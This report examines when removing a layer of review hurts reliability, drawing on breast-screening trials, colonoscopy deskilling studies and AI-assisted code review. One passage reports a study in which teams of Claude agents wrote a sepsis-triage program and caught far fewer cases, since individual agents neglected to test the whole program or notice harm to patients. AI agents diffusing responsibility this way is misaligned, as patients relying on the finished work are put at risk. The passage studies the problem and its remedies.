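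Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, explains shirking through incentives. Each member of a team chooses how carefully to look for an error, careful checking takes effort, and everyone is punished if the error gets through. As the team grows, each member's care makes less difference, so each checks less carefully. Whether the team becomes more reliable depends on how quickly the effort of checking rises as a member tries to miss fewer errors.

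Lijo's search formula is the exact borderline case of Cheng's condition. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error, finding one takes 5 minutes on average, and each reviewer's penalty for a missed error is equivalent to 600 minutes. Ignoring repair time, a lone reviewer checks for about 12.4 minutes and misses 8.3% of errors. Two reviewers who share the work equally each check for about 6.2 minutes and miss 29%, but together they also miss 8.3%. Removing one of them would therefore change neither false acceptances nor total checking time. This example shows that shirking could cancel the entire benefit of another layer. It is less useful as a forecast, because reviewers in real organizations may care about their work for reasons other than punishment.

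AI agents working in a team can also neglect problems they would handle alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first reported this pattern, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated its causes. In one task, either a single Claude model or a team of nine copies wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for part of the program. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both with the patients in the test.

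The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for two Opus models and 5 or less for two others. Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether separate agents reviewed each programmer, the programmers reviewed each other or the manager reviewed everything, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

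Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, these behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the first task, had the smallest in the second.

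The 84% figure may be biased because another AI model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts after learning how each program had performed, although it had to support its judgments with quotations. No program could meet both goals, so the teams' lower scores partly reflect a different trade-off between missed cases and cost, rather than a worse ability to recognize sepsis. The study also tested only Claude models. Still, its results on added reviewers support Sagan's warning that another layer may contribute little if nobody is responsible for the overall result. Removing such a layer would therefore do little harm.

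### Loss of skill

Deference and shirking can change as soon as an organization rearranges its reviewers, but lost skill may take longer to recover. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

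The share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when an AI was also looking for growths.

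The decline may have other causes. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that heavier workloads could have caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The decline was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

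A newer study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

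| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, but the results don't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the two intervals overlap.

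The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish result would reflect reduced attention more than lost skill, and an organization could reverse it fairly easily.

If skill does decline, removing a human colleague becomes riskier than an early test would indicate, because the remaining person becomes a weaker safeguard when the AI fails or is unavailable. Comparing results with and without AI after the decline could also overstate the AI's benefit. In the same three months at the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, an apparent benefit of about three percentage points, but the same doctors had found them in 28.4% before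 the AI arrived.

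## What did breast screening trials find when a human reading was removed?

Most European breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, which is called *double reading*. In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires it. If both readers think a scan is normal, the woman returns to routine screening. If they disagree, the scan usually goes to arbitration by a third reader or a small panel. Some English services also arbitrate scans that both readers found suspicious, often because the service has been recalling too many women.

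In this section, the proposal is always "this scan is normal", so a missed cancer is a false acceptance and a needless recall is a false rejection. Doctors report *specificity*, the share of healthy women whom screening clears, which is g, and *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that it finds, which is 1 − b. (This is not the sensitivity, d′, of signal detection theory.)

If one reader's suspicion is enough to recall a woman, double reading is serial review. If an arbitrator settles disagreements, the decision becomes a majority vote of three. If arbitrators review every recall, they can also clear a scan that both readers flagged. Under either rule, arbitrators never see a scan that both readers passed, so, according to the NHS guidance, they can reduce needless recalls but can't increase the number of cancers found.

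Breast screening is an unusually good test of the theory because researchers can usually find out whether a reading was correct. Further tests settle most recalls, and cancer registries record *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. The samples are large, and researchers can compare two arrangements on similar groups of women or on the same scans. The main weakness is that an interval cancer isn't always a reviewer's mistake. When researchers re-examined earlier scans, they found highly suspicious signs in only about 20–30% of cases, and some of the other tumours may not have existed when the scans were taken.

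### What a second reader adds without AI

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* compared one radiologist with two on 99,013 screens. The second radiologist, who couldn't see the first's opinion, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. Removing the second reader would therefore have increased missed cancers and reduced needless recalls, as the theory predicts for serial review. Leaving aside the cost of reading, removal would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer did less than about 6.5 times as much harm as a needless recall. Removal would save about 1,200 readings for each additional cancer missed.

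When double reading includes arbitration, removing the second reader can increase both missed cancers and needless recalls, just as both errors rose in the theoretical example when one reviewer replaced a majority of three. A British study of 805,206 women, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, found that double reading with arbitration detected more cancers and recalled fewer women than single reading. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, however, adding a second radiologist and a consensus discussion raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6% but also raised recalls slightly, from 1.24% to 1.36%. A programme that recalls so few women may have few needless recalls for a discussion to remove.

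### One reader for most scans

The strongest evidence on AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening in 2021 and 2022. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each scan in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists viewed after first reading the scan without marks. Their instructions were to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms.

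*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's recalls and detected cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
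|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Human readings fell by 44%, with no sign of an increase in either error. The trial's main test compared interval cancer rates. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening *noninferior*, or not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it met that standard.

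This result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely but doesn't establish a decrease. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant. A true reduction of that size would be clinically relevant, but the data are also compatible with no reduction.

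The 20% margin, like κ, reflects a judgment about trade-offs. Lång and colleagues say they chose it by considering reading work and interval cancers together. In a group the size of MASAI's AI arm, a 20% increase would mean about 19 more interval cancers in exchange for about 48,000 fewer readings, or one more cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. A health service that considered this a bad trade would need a stricter test than the one MASAI passed.

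The increase in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. Gommers and colleagues' sensitivity figures match cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. The AI arm had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two arms should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the other 65 would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never, without AI.

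Finding a cancer one screening round earlier can make it easier to treat, but some cancers would never have caused trouble, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Each such detection is a false rejection that appears as a success in the trial's results. Hernström and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI arm also had 23 more *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. About half of that increase was in the most aggressive grade and none was in the least aggressive, which suggests that harmless growths don't account for most of it.

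### Why triage removes the least useful readings

An interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,000 women shows where the AI arm found its cancers.

| AI risk score | Scans | Human readers | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One, with AI marks | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two, with AI marks | 208 | 72.3 |

The theoretical examples used one κ for all proposals, but a risk score separates proposals with very different odds of being bad. Based on the cancers found, κ was more than 300 times as high for scans with a score of 10 as for those with a score of 1 to 7. Under the removal rule, one reader can therefore be better for low-scoring scans and two for high-scoring ones in the same clinic.

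In the study of 99,013 screens, a second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%. In MASAI's interim analysis, single readers found 36 cancers in the scans they read alone. A similar increase there would have meant about five more cancers and required almost 37,000 more readings. That is more than 7,000 readings per additional cancer, compared with about 1,200 when the second reader read everything. The estimate of five could be too low, because cancers in low-scoring scans may be unusually faint, and single readers may miss more of them.

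### No reader for low-risk scans

The Spanish trial AITIC removed both human readings from scans that the AI rated low risk. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women whose scans went through two procedures in parallel. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This paired design compares the procedures on the same women, so differences between groups can't explain the result.

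The AI cleared about two-thirds of the scans, and radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, according to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI procedure failed the noninferiority test for recalls, and the confidence interval for the increase, from 9.0% to 20.6%, lies entirely above zero, which is evidence that recalls did rise.

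The AI procedure thus recalled about seven more women per 1,000, one with cancer and six without. In the study of 99,013 screens, adding a second human reader produced a similar ratio, with 6.5 needless recalls for each additional cancer found. In AITIC, however, radiologists did only about a third of their former work.

In the model, removing a serial reviewer has the opposite effect, with more missed cancers and fewer needless recalls. AITIC's result is still compatible with the model. A scan that the AI cleared by itself could not lead to a recall, so removing its human readers could only reduce recalls and detected cancers. The increases in both must have come from the remaining third of scans, which two people still read, but now with AI support, and that support evidently changed the results more than the removal did.

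The results also differed by type of imaging. With ordinary mammography, the AI procedure found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Other women had *tomosynthesis*, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture so that overlapping tissue hides less. For them, detection and recalls stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. This comes closer than the mammography result to a case where removing a human reading saves work without affecting errors. Perhaps radiologists already miss less with tomosynthesis, so AI support has less to add.

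AITIC's main outcomes were workload, detection and recalls, but not interval cancers, so they can't show how many cancers both procedures missed. MASAI used the same version of the same AI, and its increase in recalls was smaller (8%) and could have been due to chance. The two trials differed in country, imaging and usual recall rate as well as in how they used the AI, so we can't say which difference mattered.

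### An AI in place of the second reader

MASAI and AITIC used AI for triage, but AI can also replace the second reader on every scan. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement, including the arbitration that follows, in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They combined the first reader's original decision with the result from a Google AI for old scans of 45,602 women from two NHS screening centres in London. Twenty-two present-day readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. Their decisions did not affect any patient's care, so this was a realistic exercise rather than a trial.

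The women's records covered the 39 months after each scan, so Warren and colleagues could check whether the AI had flagged women whose cancer was diagnosed later, either between screenings or at the next one, three years after the scan.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after arbitration | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
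| Later interval cancers flagged (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening flagged (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

(The figure of 100% is true by definition, because these are the cancers that the original readers caught.)

Replacing the second human with the AI raised the number of interval cancers flagged before arbitration from 21 to 44 of the 136. After arbitration, 8 were still flagged with two humans and 12 with the human and AI. Arbitration removed most of the AI's additional warnings along with its additional false alarms, and the two arrangements had nearly the same final error rates. Sensitivity for all cancers was 48.0% with two humans and 49.2% with the human and AI, and specificity was 96.5% and 96.8%, respectively.

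The arbitrators overruled 93 correct warnings from the AI and 2,307 false alarms, or about 25 false alarms for each correct warning. Overruling all of them was better than recalling all these women if a missed cancer does less than 25 times as much harm as a needless recall. But for later cancers, the arbitrators could hardly tell correct warnings from false ones. The AI had flagged about 105 of the women with later cancers, and the arbitrators overruled it in 80 of those cases, or about three-quarters, almost the same share as for false alarms (74%). They did much better with cancers that the original readers had also caught, overruling the AI only 13 times.

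The arbitrators had a difficult task because 93% of the cases they saw came from healthy women. Some of the AI's correct warnings were also less useful than the totals suggest. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. A recall might still have led doctors to the cancer, but an arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot had good reason to dismiss the warning.

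The arbitrators may also have relied too much on women's earlier scans, which the AI did not look at. Earlier scans were available in 75% of the cases in which arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have been reassured when they saw no change between scans. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no reasons or confidence scores. Misplaced boxes were unusually common in the cases in which arbitrators wrongly overruled it.

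Arbitrators also discard correct warnings from people. Two human readers flagged 15.4% of interval cancers, but only 5.9% were still flagged after arbitration. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two earlier studies in which interval cancers were more common among women whose suspicious scans had been dismissed at a consensus meeting than among women whom both readers had cleared.

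### More disagreements to settle

Replacing the second reader with an AI halved the number of initial human readings on the scans that the AI could process, but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. Allowing for the extra arbitrations, and assuming that each takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%. The AI couldn't process 8.7% of the original sample, including scans of women with breast implants, and these scans would still need two human readers.

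Disagreements rose partly because the AI raised more false alarms than the second human reader did. The AI probably also disagreed more often because it judged the scan without seeing the first reader's opinion. In four of the five NHS services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second human reader could see that opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The extra disagreements are useful if someone can tell which side is right, but each one takes time to resolve.

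Kelly and colleagues studied the same Google AI on the scans of 115,973 women. Pairing the AI with the first reader raised cancer detection by 17.7% in services that arbitrate all recalls and 20.2% in services that arbitrate only disagreements. Total reading time fell by 32% and arbitrations rose by 60%. However, the detection figures count every cancer flagged by either reader before arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, where people did arbitrate, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Forecasts that leave out this final human review can therefore greatly overstate how much an AI reader will improve detection.

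Warren and colleagues concluded that the AI arrangement was noninferior in both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of five percentage points for each. That margin is very loose for specificity. With two human readers, 3.5% of healthy women were recalled needlessly, so the rate could have more than doubled and still been within the margin. The results were close enough that this didn't matter, but they suggest that later studies consider different margins for sensitivity and specificity.

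### Thresholds and arbitration rules

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi and colleagues' review of 13 studies, pooled the results of about a million screens. Screening with AI found 1% more cancers than conventional screening, a difference that chance could explain, and recalled the same share of women. These averages combine ways of using the AI that had very different results.

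| | Cancers found, relative to conventional reading | Recalls, relative to conventional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| AI replaces one reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |

Triage looks better, with fewer recalls and no loss of detection. But Sossavi and colleagues note that each triage study set its threshold to preserve the programme's usual detection rate, so the stable detection is partly a result of the design. The reduction in recalls at that detection rate is more informative, although AITIC later found an increase in recalls. Most of the 13 studies were simulations on old scans, and six did not follow up women with normal results to look for interval cancers.

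When an AI replaces one reader, the outcome depends heavily on how the programme settles disagreements. In a German simulation that recalled every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flagged, recalls rose from 13.4% to 25.5%, without finding any more cancers than conventional reading. These recall figures are the maximum possible, because nobody arbitrated the disagreements. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish trial of 55,581 women, human readers discussed the disagreements. The AI and one radiologist found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and recalled slightly fewer women. Cases for discussion fell by 21%, whereas arbitrations quadrupled in an Australian simulation.

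Whether an AI can replace a second reader also depends on the AI's threshold. Researchers in Denmark tried two thresholds for the same AI on the same 257,671 scans. At the more sensitive threshold, the AI and a radiologist detected 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.74 for two radiologists, and recalls rose by about a quarter. At the less sensitive threshold, recalls stayed the same, but detection fell to 5.13. Neither fall in detection was statistically significant.

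A threshold that works on old scans may also fail on new ones. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran their AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using scans from 2016. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Scanner models may be part of the reason. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model.

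A service can also choose how to use AI based on its priorities. A Scottish service tested 17 ways of using one AI. De Vries and colleagues report that the main one found 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading without increasing recalls, and could reduce the workload by up to 31%. Others reduced the workload further or reduced recalls.

### Separating removal from assistance

MASAI and AITIC removed some human readings and, at the same time, gave the remaining radiologists AI scores or marks. To separate the effects of these two changes, a trial would need four groups: one reader and two readers, each with and without AI. None of these AI studies included a single reader without AI, so the best evidence on that arrangement comes from studies of ordinary double reading, in which one reader found fewer cancers than two.

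In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues compared screening with and without AI support among 463,094 women in Germany. Two radiologists read every scan in both groups. They detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were nearly equal. AI support may therefore produce an improvement about as large as AITIC's without removing either reader.

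The German study did not assign women at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that the more precise estimates of improved detection come from studies without random assignment. We would expect this pattern if such differences were inflating the results. The same caution applies to the Danish figures in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI, needless recalls fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third.

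If AI support accounts for most of the improvement, a service that adopts AI could also keep both readers and give the AI to each of them. MASAI did not test this option. It showed only that AI with fewer readings performed at least about as well as the old system. The rough estimate of one additional cancer for every 7,000 or so readings suggests that a second reader would have added little on low-scoring scans, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

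MASAI's lone readers also worked in favourable conditions. The clinic kept separate lists for single and double reading, so radiologists knew when nobody else would read a scan, which may have made them more careful. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, and most of the 16 radiologists had more than five. The radiologists also knew each scan's risk score, which Lång and colleagues intended to influence their judgment, expecting fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones.

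In MASAI's comparison arm, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. This is normal practice in that region, but it probably made the two readers' mistakes more alike. The NHS guidance cites evidence that hiding the first opinion increases sensitivity and reduces specificity. A clinic whose second readers don't see the first opinion could therefore lose more by removing them than MASAI's results suggest.

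The trial took place in one Swedish screening programme, where one group of radiologists read all the scans using one AI system and one type of X-ray machine. Recruitment lasted 20 months. Lång and colleagues found no sign that the AI was leading radiologists to make needless recalls, but they warn that reliance on the AI could grow if people come to regard it as safe.

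## What has happened to software quality as human code review has declined?

Software has no equivalent of the cancer registries that eventually show a screening service how many cancers its readers missed. A bad change may crash a program within minutes or go unnoticed for years. Studies of code review therefore tend to count what is easy to see, such as the number of changes that a person reviewed and the number that developers later undid.

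When a programmer opens a pull request, the project can merge the change into the shared code, close the request without merging it, or leave it open for more work. Developers can revert (undo) a merged change that causes trouble. Reviewers are supposed to catch defects before the merge. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out that review also spreads knowledge of the code, trains newcomers and keeps team members aware of each other's work. A company that drops human review could lose these benefits without its error rates changing immediately.

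### One company's record

The most detailed record of a company moving away from human review comes from He and colleagues. The company sells online customer-support software to businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without setting spending limits. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when and how heavily each developer used AI.

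Developers started using AI at different times, so the study could compare each person's monthly output before and after, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output per active developer roughly doubled. The study's main estimate is that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

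| | Before the shift | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Number of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

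The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from about 89% in early 2025 to 68%, but the number reviewed more than doubled because total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, about 890 had a human review and 110 did not. Later, the equivalent figures were about 2,100 and 990, so the number without human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many.

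The study's measures of quality did not get worse. The share of reverts fell slightly. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their own work more often after merging AI-written changes. Within a week of such a merge, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other merges, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were busier in general, not just with fixes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

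The study provides much weaker evidence about the effect of removing human review than about the effect of using AI on output. Some developers adopted AI earlier than others, so comparing them can isolate its effect on output. But review changed for everyone at about the same time, so no group kept the old process for comparison. Coding models also improved during these months. If AI-written changes became more reliable as human checking decreased, the revert rate could have stayed flat even though each bad change was more likely to get through.

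Human reviewing capacity was clearly short, and the resulting delay is one drawback of keeping human reviewers. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit (saved change) to merge. This figure fell in early 2026, but mainly because fewer changes waited for a person to comment on them. Among those with a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more, compared with about 63 before the surge.

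### What reverts miss

Revert counts leave out undiscovered security holes, working code that is hard to modify, and bad changes that developers patch instead of undoing. The study estimates that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, 1.8 times as many pull requests overall and 1.4 times as many reverts. This pattern could arise because more bugs were getting through and developers were patching them, or because AI had made it easier to work through a backlog of old bugs. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also identified fixes mostly from titles, which AI tools write in a more regular style than people do, so part of the increase may come from fixes being easier to identify.

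Pull requests with the AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same developers in the same month. Developers rarely used the label on changes that undo other changes, but this result doesn't measure how often they had to undo AI-written ones.

Failures that take longer to develop may not have appeared yet, because AI had been writing most of the company's changes for less than a year when the data ended. Evidence on maintainability from elsewhere is mixed. He and colleagues cite research in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, sped up development in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later had to extend code written with AI's help found it no harder to maintain.

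### How often does nobody review AI-written code?

Researchers can count reviews in thousands of public GitHub projects, but their estimates of how many AI-written changes go unreviewed range from 2% to 79%. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) both used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that AI agents wrote or helped write. Agarwal and colleagues used a different collection and followed its projects into early 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public code from 224 organizations with AI projects, up to June 2026.

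| Study | Changes counted | Meaning of "unreviewed" | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Merged; AI-written ones submitted from a person's account | No review or comment except from the author or AI bots | 79% | 20% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged; AI-written ones submitted from a bot's account | Same | 2% | 20% |
| Duma and colleagues | All, in projects with at least 100 stars (a measure of popularity) | No review by a person or an AI | 61% | – |
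| Duma and colleagues | Only projects that also appear in the human sample | Same | 29% | 35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, mid-2025 | No human review | over 50% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, early 2026 | Same | about 14% | about 14% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, late 2025 to mid-2026 | No formal review by a person other than the author | about 28% | about 20% |

Much of the gap between 79% and 2% probably comes from differences in whose account submitted the code. When a developer has an AI write a change and submits it personally, the developer is the author, so their own reading doesn't count as a review. If the AI submits the same change from its own account, a comment by that developer does count. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had given the AI the task. AI-written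 changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

The choice of projects matters almost as much. In the data from Duma and colleagues, the unreviewed share of AI-written changes drops from 61% to 29% once the comparison includes only projects that also supplied human-written changes, which suggests that many of the excluded projects rarely review anything. In the projects with both kinds of changes, the study's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of AI-written changes and 31% of human-written ones. But some of this apparent review consists of people directing an AI agent. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

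The studies also disagree about whether review is declining. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects that had often merged AI-written changes unread in mid-2025 were reviewing them about as often as human-written ones by early 2026. They cite another group's finding that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with AI-written code. Both findings can be true, since a project may review nearly every change while each reviewer looks less closely.

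Bodkin and colleagues found signs that people are reviewing code less closely. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, although the gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. But human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate for changes without detectable AI use. For changes with detectable AI use, the rate was 36% of the early-2024 rate for all changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If total output grew by a similar factor, reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before, but spreading them over almost three times as much code. Accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter received the least attention. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their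 changes, down from about half.

These counts don't show whether the unreviewed changes were worse. Projects may reasonably merge trivial changes without review, and Gao and colleagues suspect that many AI-assisted changes were easy tasks.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

If AI reviewers find the same bugs as people, the loss of human review matters less. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* with 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The AI agents were not told that each change contained a bug, but they could search the rest of the code. They ranked their findings by severity, and a bug counted as detected if it was among the top five.

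The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, at a cost of about $3 per review. Its overall rate of 71.9% compares with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. From these figures we can calculate how many of the bugs would get past each arrangement:

| Reviewers | Confirmed bugs missed |
|---|---|
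| Human reviewers alone | 50% |
| Best AI agent alone | 28% |
| Both | 18% |

Replacing the human reviewers with this agent would have let fewer of these bugs through. Keeping both would have let through fewer still, and an organization that had both and then removed the people would have increased its missed bugs by more than half. 18% of the bugs got past both, compared with the 14% expected if their misses were independent, which implies a vote correlation of only about 0.17. This is lower than the correlations between AI models, which makes a human and an AI a good pair. The correlation could be higher for AI-written code, because the AI author and AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs, and many of the changes in this test predate coding agents.

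The 50% human miss rate calls for caution because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. They did find nearly equal numbers when they searched the projects' histories, but neither group includes bugs that nobody ever found. The test also measures only false acceptances. The best agent made about six comments per change, and nobody scored how many were false alarms.

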